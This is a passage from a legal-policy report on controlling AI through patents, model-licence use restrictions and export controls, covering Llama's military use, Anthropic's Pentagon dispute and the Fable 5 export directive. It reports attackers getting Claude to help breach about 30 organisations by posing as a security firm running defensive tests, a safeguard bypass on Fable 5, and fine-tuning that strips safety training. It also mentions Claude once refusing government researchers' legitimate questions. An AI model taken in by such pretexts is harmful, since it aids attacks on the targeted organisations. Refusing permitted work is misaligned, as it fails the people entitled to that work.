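An activist who owned the patent could not keep the method from the American government. Scheinerman and Sherkow explain that the government may use any patented invention without the owner's permission if it pays reasonable compensation. A military agency did this in the late 1950s to get a cheaper supply of the antibiotic tetracycline. The rule also covers contractors who work for the government with its consent, so an AI company could use the method in a military system without the activist's permission.

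If federal grants paid for the research, the government can use the patented invention for free. It also has "march-in" rights, which let the funding agency force the owner to license the patent to others if the owner has not put the invention to practical use. An activist who patents a method to shelve it closely fits that description. As of 2021, no agency had formally used these rights.

Other countries can grant compulsory licences, like those that Congress once allowed for nuclear patents. Brazil, India, Thailand and others have done so, mainly for medicines. The TRIPS agreement relaxes the procedure in a national emergency. The Paris Convention, an older treaty, also lets countries grant compulsory licences if the owner fails to use an invention for several years without a legitimate reason. An activist would say that safety is a legitimate reason, but a government that wanted the technology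 might well disagree.

### Borders and the twenty-year term

A patent applies only in the country that grants it, so an activist would need one in every country where a laboratory might use the method. Different owners can also control the same technology in different countries. For CRISPR, the Broad Institute has the stronger patent position in the United States, while the University of California has it in Europe and China.

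A laboratory infringes an American patent on a training method only if it carries out the steps in the United States, so it could train the model abroad and bring the weights back. American law does restrict imports of products made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers manufactured goods and not information. A patent on FlashAttention would be harder to avoid this way because FlashAttention also speeds up inference, and a company that used it to serve customers from American data centres would still infringe. The post argues that American patents would have a wide effect while the United States leads the industry, which is reasonable as long as moving the computing abroad costs more than the patent does.

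The post warns that if someone invented a dangerous technology more than 20 years before others would have, the patent would expire too soon and the technology would only arrive earlier. This is a minor worry in AI, where many methods become obsolete in much less than 20 years. The wait for a grant matters more, because an owner cannot get an injunction until the patent office grants the patent. A useful method may spread through the industry before then, even if the grant is as quick as OpenAI's fastest.

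### Pushing developers towards less safe methods

Even if an activist overcame every obstacle to blocking a method with a patent, developers who could not use that method would look for another one, which might be more dangerous. People who ignore patents would still have the better, patented method.

Invented figures show how this could happen. A training run costs $100 million with the patented method, $130 million with the next best version of the same design, and $105 million with a different design. The different design is harder to monitor because its reasoning takes place in internal numbers that people cannot read. The developer would prefer the patented method, but if the patent ruled it out, the developer would switch to the different design for only $5 million more. The patent would barely slow the developer down, and the public would get a less transparent model.

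The activist could try to patent the substitutes too, which is the reasoning behind patenting every design. This would require most of the leading researchers to join, and if they were all willing to, they could simply agree not to build the systems. A more modest argument for patenting is that even a short delay is worth having as one measure among several, but this holds only if the substitutes are no more dangerous than the original.

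A better reply is that the owner need not block the method completely. It could license FlashAttention to any laboratory that let outside experts test its models, as Esvelt wanted to license gene drives to scientists who disclosed their plans. The patent would then give developers an incentive to be safer, worth up to $5 million in the example, and few would need to switch methods. The owner would still find it hard to detect infringement and enforce the patent.

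One objection in the post's comments is that the proposal resembles gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. The author replies that somebody will invent a profitable technology anyway, so an activist who invents it first adds little danger. This is plausible if laboratories are close to finding the method, but much less so if only the activist has thought of it.

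The author gave up on the plan for AI because of the other objection. Technology companies often protect themselves by collecting patents and trading licences, so activist lawsuits could lead AI laboratories to file for patents and thereby reveal methods they now keep secret. The commenter's mechanism is doubtful, because a company's own patents are no defence against an activist that makes no products and does not want a licence. But a laboratory could stop activists from patenting a method by publishing it first, which would also reveal the secret.

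### Private limits and public regulation

Private limits have some advantages over regulation. Guerrini and colleagues point out that a patent owner can act without waiting for many groups to agree. The owner developed the technology, so it may foresee harmful uses before officials do, and it can fit the terms to each licensee. Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines. Because patents expire, a licence can also restrict a disputed use temporarily while legislators decide what to do about it.

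Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, accept much of this but doubt that owners can be relied on. Ethical licensing is voluntary, so an owner may drop its conditions when money is short or never adopt any. Owners can also use the same power for other ends. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests, until the Supreme Court invalidated key claims in 2013. Feeney and colleagues also fear that private limits could make regulation seem less urgent to governments.

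Patent owners have no mandate to decide for everyone else whether a method should be kept off the market. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* argues that activist inventors would be among the best people to direct technology, since they would need both expertise and unusual altruism. But experts disagree about ethics. For example, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation restricted what scientists could do with its patented human stem cells, and some scientists saw the limits as religious interference in research, according to *Patent protection for CRISPR* (Sherkow, 2017).

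Some proposals would give the public more say. Scheinerman and Sherkow suggest that patent owners could consult citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen people who study an issue and make recommendations. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of technology policy, proposes a government committee that would decide when to control gene editing through patents, partly modelled on the American rules for atomic energy. Feeney and colleagues reply that people would fight over who sits on the committee, and that this approach could lose the speed that makes private licensing attractive. They would rather have an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization advise member countries, alongside ordinary regulation.

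A patent owner's limit on a technology is easiest to defend when public bodies have already taken the same position. The Broad barred the use of its technology for sterile seeds after a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. Its licence to Editas went further, because it forbids editing embryos for any purpose, including basic research of a kind that many scientists and ethicists thought should continue. A patent holder that blocked FlashAttention would have the weakest claim, because it would be withholding a lawful, general-purpose technique from users such as hospitals and software companies based on its own forecast of where AI research was heading. Nobody outside the organisation could vote it out or make it reconsider.

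## Do use restrictions in AI model licences work?

Developers who want to limit what others do with a model mostly rely on licence terms, not patents. A use restriction is a licence term that forbids certain uses, such as writing malware. It works fairly well when the developer runs the model itself and can close a customer's account. It is much less effective for an open-weight model, because the developer has to find whoever is misusing a copy and then find a legal ground to sue them.

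### How a restriction binds

Use restrictions usually rest on contract law. Someone who ticks a box before downloading a model has probably agreed to its terms, and the developer can sue them for breaking those terms. But the claim may be worth little, because contract damages normally compensate the developer's own loss, and a developer that gave the model away has often lost nothing when somebody misuses it.

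If copyright protected model weights, which most scholars doubt, developers could also enforce it against people who never agreed to the licence. Even then, breaking a licence term does not always infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players of an online game broke their contract, but did not infringe copyright, when they used banned software that played for them. The ban had too little to do with copying or the other acts that copyright controls. Using a model for surveillance when its licence forbids it might likewise not infringe copyright. The developer might argue that running a model copies its weights into memory, but Blizzard made much the same argument about its game and lost.

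A developer that controls the account can simply close it, without having to prove a loss.

Suppose the company with the exploit-writing model publishes its weights under a licence that forbids attacks. A start-up downloads the model, trains it further and uploads the result under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A programmer builds a tool on the start-up's version, and a criminal uses the tool to shut down a hospital's computers.

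- The company can sue the start-up for breach of contract, because the start-up accepted the licence and then dropped its terms.
- The company has no contract with the programmer or the criminal, so it would need a copyright claim against them.
- The start-up cannot complain that either of them broke a use restriction, because the MIT licence contains none.
- The hospital is not a party to any of these licences. It can sue the criminal under ordinary law, as it could if the model had no licence at all.

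### Three sets of terms compared

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets anyone download and modify a model but forbids a list of harmful uses. BigCode, an open research project, released its code-writing model StarCoder under one in 2023. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 is a more commercial open-weight licence. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy governs models that customers can normally use only through Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers.

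| Term | StarCoder's RAIL | Llama 4 licence | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A copy of the weights | A copy of the weights, but companies with over 700 million monthly users must ask Meta first | Access to the model, without a copy |
| Hacking | No malware or other content meant to harm electronic systems | No malicious code or interference with computer systems | No malware or attacks; finding flaws with the system owner's consent is allowed |
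| Military use | No specific ban | No military, warfare or espionage uses | No weapons development; Anthropic can agree different terms with governments |
| Passing the model on | The next user's agreement must include the use restrictions | The next user must receive a copy of the licence | The user has no copy to pass on |
| Response to a breach | A lawsuit | Ending the licence, after which the user must delete the model | Limiting, suspending or closing the account |

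All three forbid malware, but they separate attack from defence by the user's purpose or the owner's consent, and the code itself may show neither. An exploit a bank ordered to test its own network can be identical to one a thief ordered. A user can therefore get round the restriction by describing the work as a security test, much as a patent applicant can.

StarCoder's licence is meant to create a chain of contracts, in which everyone who passes the model on binds the next person to the restrictions. If one person leaves the clause out, anyone who gets the model through them won't have agreed to the restrictions. Meta's limit on very large companies is probably easier to enforce than its ban on espionage, because few companies have 700 million users, and all of them have lawyers and are easy to find.

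Anthropic supplements its written terms with two other protections on the commercial version of its model, Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The company trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

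### What happens to the terms as models spread

Many developers have adopted licences of this kind. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff and colleagues, 2024) reports that around 40,000 software and model repositories used them by the end of 2023. A larger count, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covers models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Of the models there that had a licence label in April 2025, 19.0% had a licence written for AI, such as a RAIL or one of Meta's licences, and 62.8% had a permissive licence, such as MIT, which asks for little more than credit to the author.

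The researchers then searched Python code on GitHub for the names of popular models, checked that the code actually ran each model, and compared the project's licence with the model's. The licences conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI licence and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI licence kept that type of licence.

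The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Only 3.2% of links conflict under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were written for conventional software and don't cover the terms of AI licences. Many GitHub projects contain no copy of the model they use. Their code names the model, and the user's computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face. Licences like StarCoder's require people to pass on the restrictions when they distribute the model or a modified version, so a project that only names the model may not breach any licence. But its users won't learn from the project's own licence that some uses of the model are forbidden.

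Much of this looks like carelessness. The researchers' software could find a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so most of the developers could have complied by choosing a different licence.

Using a different sample, the same group's *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a set of training data through a model to a GitHub application. Where a model had an AI licence, applications kept it in 4.2% of cases and used a permissive licence in 77.9%. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped its terms, a higher rate than average.

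The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that compliance improved, because the later study covers only models that disclose their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, whose developers may be more or less careful than most. The study also found that conventional copyleft licences, which keep software open, carried over from model to application 39.0% of the time. Jewitt and colleagues point out that programmers have had tools for tracking copyleft for decades, while nothing comparable exists for AI licences. With better tools, developers might therefore keep more of the AI licences' terms.

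Developers who modify models often change the licence before anyone builds an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that when licences changed between a model and its descendants, they usually moved from restrictive licences, such as those for Llama, Google's Gemma and the RAIL family, towards permissive ones. The study suggests that pressure to be open outweighs developers' fear of being sued.

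All of these studies track labels, and their figures are good evidence that many users never see the restrictions. None of the studies measures whether anyone did what the licence forbids. Labels can't show this, because a harmless chatbot may lack the right label and a criminal may leave the licence file untouched.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an open-weight licence involved Meta's Llama. Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had used the model to build a military chatbot. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science, had described the work in a paper that June. They further trained an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters on military material to create ChatBIT, which they intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The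 researchers did not say in the paper whether the army had put it into service.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also said that a single outdated model was unimportant given how much China was already spending on AI. There is no public record of Meta suing anyone over the use. A lawsuit would have been difficult because Meta would have needed a court whose orders the researchers would obey, and it might not have had a contract with them. The weights of the first Llama leaked online within about a week of its release in early 2023, so anyone who used a leaked copy may never have accepted Meta's terms.

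Three days after the report, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. It later extended the offer to allied governments. These were exceptions, and the published policy for Llama 4 still bans military use in general.

The ban had therefore probably affected American contractors more than the Chinese army. A company like Lockheed Martin avoids breaking licences, so it needed Meta's permission, while the researchers in China evidently did not wait for it. ChatBIT is a poor guide to how much harm an open model can do, because it was small and there is no evidence that anyone used it in an operation. But it shows that a military ban in a licence does not keep a published model from a foreign army.

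### Are the terms enforceable?

Henderson and Lemley think many responsible-use terms in open-weight licences are probably unenforceable. They argue that copyright in weights is weak and that many users have no contract with the developer. Where contracts do exist, federal copyright law may override some of them, because a contract that controls copying can recreate a right that Congress withheld. Competition law might also defeat terms that shut out rivals, such as a ban on using a model's answers to train another model.

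American courts disagree about how far copyright law overrides contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of telephone listings on a disc, although copyright did not protect the listings. The court reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who accept it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics because the claim was really about copying. Courts are more likely to enforce a ban on writing malware than a ban on copying, because the malware ban concerns what people do with the model.

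Supporters of these licences also argue that a developer can form a contract with at least the first user by making users identify themselves and accept the terms before they download anything. Contractor and colleagues argued in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, whereas a licence can give the same limits legal force. Even without a lawsuit, a licence can give a company's lawyers a reason to reject a project, or a site such as Hugging Face a reason to take down an upload that breaks the terms.

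These replies are convincing for established companies, but they don't help much with a dangerous capability. A ban on cyberattacks most needs to stop criminals and hostile states, who are likely to get a copy of the model from a stranger and unlikely to obey a civil court. Henderson and Lemley would prefer developers to rely more on technical measures, and legislators to decide which uses of AI are bad and prohibit them by statute. A statute would also bind someone who had never seen the licence.

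A dispute over training data shows what a stronger legal right can do. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label that the books' owners had never authorised. Jewitt and colleagues recount that a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic later settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The authors and publishers could act without a contract with the people who copied their books, because copyright clearly protects novels. The developer of an open-weight model probably has no comparable claim, and withdrawing the model would leave existing copies working.

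### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer that hosts its own model can see what customers ask and refuse to serve them, so it matters less if a project built on the model doesn't carry over its licence. Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5% of GitHub projects using proprietary models over the internet also had permissive licences. But each of those projects needs an account with the model's developer, who can close it.

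A developer can close an account for misuse only after noticing the misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told the model they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and closed the accounts over about ten days. The usage policy did not deter the attackers, but Anthropic could cut them off because it controlled the servers. They could still have opened new accounts or moved to another developer's model.

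Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer does not see how they use the model and cannot switch off or change their copies. The Llama licence requires users to delete the model if Meta ends the licence, but Meta has no way to check that they have. Users can also remove much of a model's safety training by training it further. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release can withhold the next version and ask websites to remove the files, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep using it.

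A model can also fall between these two cases. A developer may supply a model to one customer, without making the weights public, on computers that the developer does not control. The developer may then have no more power over that customer than over someone who downloaded an open-weight model. The American military used Claude in this way.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

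In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these terms with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

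The Pentagon objected to a private company having a veto over its operations. DW reported that its spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the restrictions added nothing useful to the law and could cause a dangerous argument during an operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

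It is not obvious why the two sides couldn't agree if the Pentagon did not want to do either of these things. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. It also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson complaining that the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards.

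On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use a different law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

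The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The statute in the case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and the court found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The Pentagon had claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but backed away from that claim after the company produced evidence that it could not see, change or shut down the models the military was using.

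On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this second statute as requiring only a reasonable judgement that the product was a risk, not a bad motive. The majority wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges cited an occasion when Claude refused to answer government researchers' questions, and evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malice too.

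The factual basis for the second ruling is open to criticism. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, which involved health researchers using the commercial version, and the California court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the appeals court also relied on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to send updates. According to the evidence in California, an update means supplying a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The court's concern still has some basis, because a test might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

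For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has overturned similar rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

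Both lawsuits were about the government's response to the restrictions, not about whether Anthropic could have enforced them. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and would probably not have known if the military had ignored them. The Pentagon nevertheless spent months trying to get them removed, which suggests that a use restriction has some force with a customer that takes its contracts seriously and wants the supplier's next model. The restrictions did not stop the military from getting AI elsewhere. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

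The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for developers who follow Henderson and Lemley's advice and rely on technical measures. The majority counted the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as evidence that the model might fail the military when needed. Developers can enforce their terms better with a model that refuses dangerous requests than with a written policy alone, but if the ruling stands, those refusals can help the Pentagon justify excluding the developer.

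## Can export licences control AI models?

Export licences suit model weights fairly well, because a company can choose whether to hand over the file. They suit hosted models less well, because people in other countries can use a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. In June 2026 the American government required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's hosted models, whereas in October China proposed to license transfers of weights but not most hosted use.

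### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set American controls on civilian and dual-use technology. Copying controlled weights to a data centre in Toronto would be an export. Moving that copy on to Brazil would be a re-export, and passing it to another company in Canada would be an in-country transfer. Each can require a licence.

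The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an employer that shows controlled technology to a French engineer in San Francisco has exported it to France, unless she is a permanent resident of the United States.

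For a hosted model, much depends on what counts as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June dispute, argues that employees who work directly with the weights probably receive controlled technology, but customers do not. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing.

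BIS had also told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software on a remote server did not count as exporting it, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

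In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about AI chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to send closed weights to any country if the developer had trained the model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability. The threshold was about twice what the most advanced models of the time had needed, so the rule initially covered no existing model.

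BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Britain. Companies from those places could receive weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of countries such as China and Russia. Their permanent employees could also work with the weights without a deemed-export licence. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips.

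The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, the rule would therefore have stopped covering closed models of similar ability.

The rule had a separate test for a closed model built on an open one. The developer needed an export licence only if its own extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For example, a company that started with an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could add up to 10^26 more, a quarter of the new total of 4 × 10^26, and export the resulting closed model without a licence.

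It makes sense to exempt weights from control when a foreign buyer can download equally capable ones for free. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for exempting open weights, which is that nobody can contain them after publication. But that does not explain why the first publication should be exempt. Under the 2025 rule, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single bank in India, but could have published them worldwide without one.

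Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that BIS stopped enforcing the rule but had not formally removed it from the regulations by mid-2026, and planned to do so by the end of September 2026. When BIS turned to Anthropic in June 2026, it therefore had no general control that it was willing to use on model weights.

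### The directive to Anthropic

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable 5 Model*. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for the government to review frontier models. Officials then heard of a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Reddie reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

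On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

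Anthropic said it had no feasible way to block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. American customers lost access even though the letter had not forbidden them to use the models. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The facts behind the directive are disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the affair a narrow misunderstanding and said that other models already on the market behaved the same way. At least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities, but Anthropic said the government had never raised this. Neither a faulty safeguard nor a hostile customer obviously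 requires a developer to exclude every foreigner, since the developer could repair the safeguard or close the customer's account.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter named the partners in an annex and removed the licence requirement for them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had been using.

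The government took a less formal approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Washington lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Sobhan, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

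Little is known about what Anthropic agreed to in return. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* says that the company and the administration worked out guardrails before the government lifted the restrictions, but it gives no terms. Anthropic may have changed the models, promised to watch its customers more closely, or persuaded officials that the danger was smaller than they had thought. The directive kept the models out of use for a time, but without knowing the terms, it is hard to tell whether it made them safer.

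### Did the government have the power?

Lutnick based his first letter on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia.

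The military intelligence provision supports a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person in every country. Under the letter, a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter identified no military intelligence use that the models made possible.

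The 2018 Act has no such list of countries, so it is a better basis for a worldwide order. However, it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. The plans for a jet engine qualify because an engineer needs them to build the engine, but the letter did not say what Fable 5 was necessary for. Mayer Brown also points out that the Commerce Department had not previously treated a whole AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

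Even if the models are technology, the government has to show that access is a release. It could rely on distillation, a method of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with the example of object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can use it to partly work out a program's source code.

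The comparison is reasonable, although distillation may give a rival more of what it wants than reverse engineering usually does. Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it could justify requiring a licence for bulk use by a foreign laboratory, but is a poor reason to cut off a customer who asks ten questions a day.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested getting around the release problem by treating individual answers as technology. If a model explained how to build a controlled weapon component, the user would plainly have received the explanation. The essay objects that Lutnick's letter controlled the models by name and did not mention particular answers. The letter also applied before anyone had asked for those answers, which again makes it a control on potential access.

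Anthropic might have claimed an exception for software that its owner has already distributed widely, which the essay calls a plausible way to avoid the licence requirement. The exception seems doubtful for Fable 5, because the public had used the software without receiving a copy. It fits a published weights file much better.

The government had other legal options, each with problems. It could have added a temporary category to the control list for models with stated technical features. Other developers would then at least have known where the limit was. It could also have used the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the statute behind those powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects "informational materials", and a model that produces text might qualify.

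### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

A customer challenged the directive before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American maker of software for litigators that employed Canadian developers working from Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that losing Fable 5 was an "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm.

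Legion claimed a contractual right and licence to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A private licence binds the developer but does not authorise it to do what the government has forbidden, so Legion also had to show that the directive was unlawful. It argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials.

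No court decided these questions. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after news that the government had rescinded the directive. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says that the case raised broader questions about government authority and that companies need clear guidelines. BIS could send a similar letter to another developer, which would have little more basis than Anthropic had for predicting a court's decision. A court might also take longer than 18 days to rule.

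The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the argument by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A companion bill, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties, but the Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

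Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove a doubt. If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to argue that a prompt and its answer amount to a release. It would still need to show that the model is an item under its jurisdiction and to choose which models to control. The 2025 rule specified which model weights to control, but BIS does not enforce it.

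### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need an export licence. The catalogue falls under China's foreign trade law and is separate from its controls on dual-use goods.

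Several of the entries cover dangerous capabilities. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code or help it escape detection, if the technology meets stated thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The draft would also ban exports of high-performance AI agents used in the same kinds of systems. AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met stated benchmarks.

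Another group of entries depends on training data. A large model that offers a service and was trained on China's "core data" would fall under a ban, and one trained on "important data" would need a licence. Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries could cover a transfer of weights even if the data stayed in China. The draft would exempt important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It would also exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and it met other conditions, including not reproducing that data in its answers.

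The entry on frontier models covers their core technology, which includes weights, source code, architecture and methods of training. A developer would need a licence to export this if the model met any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

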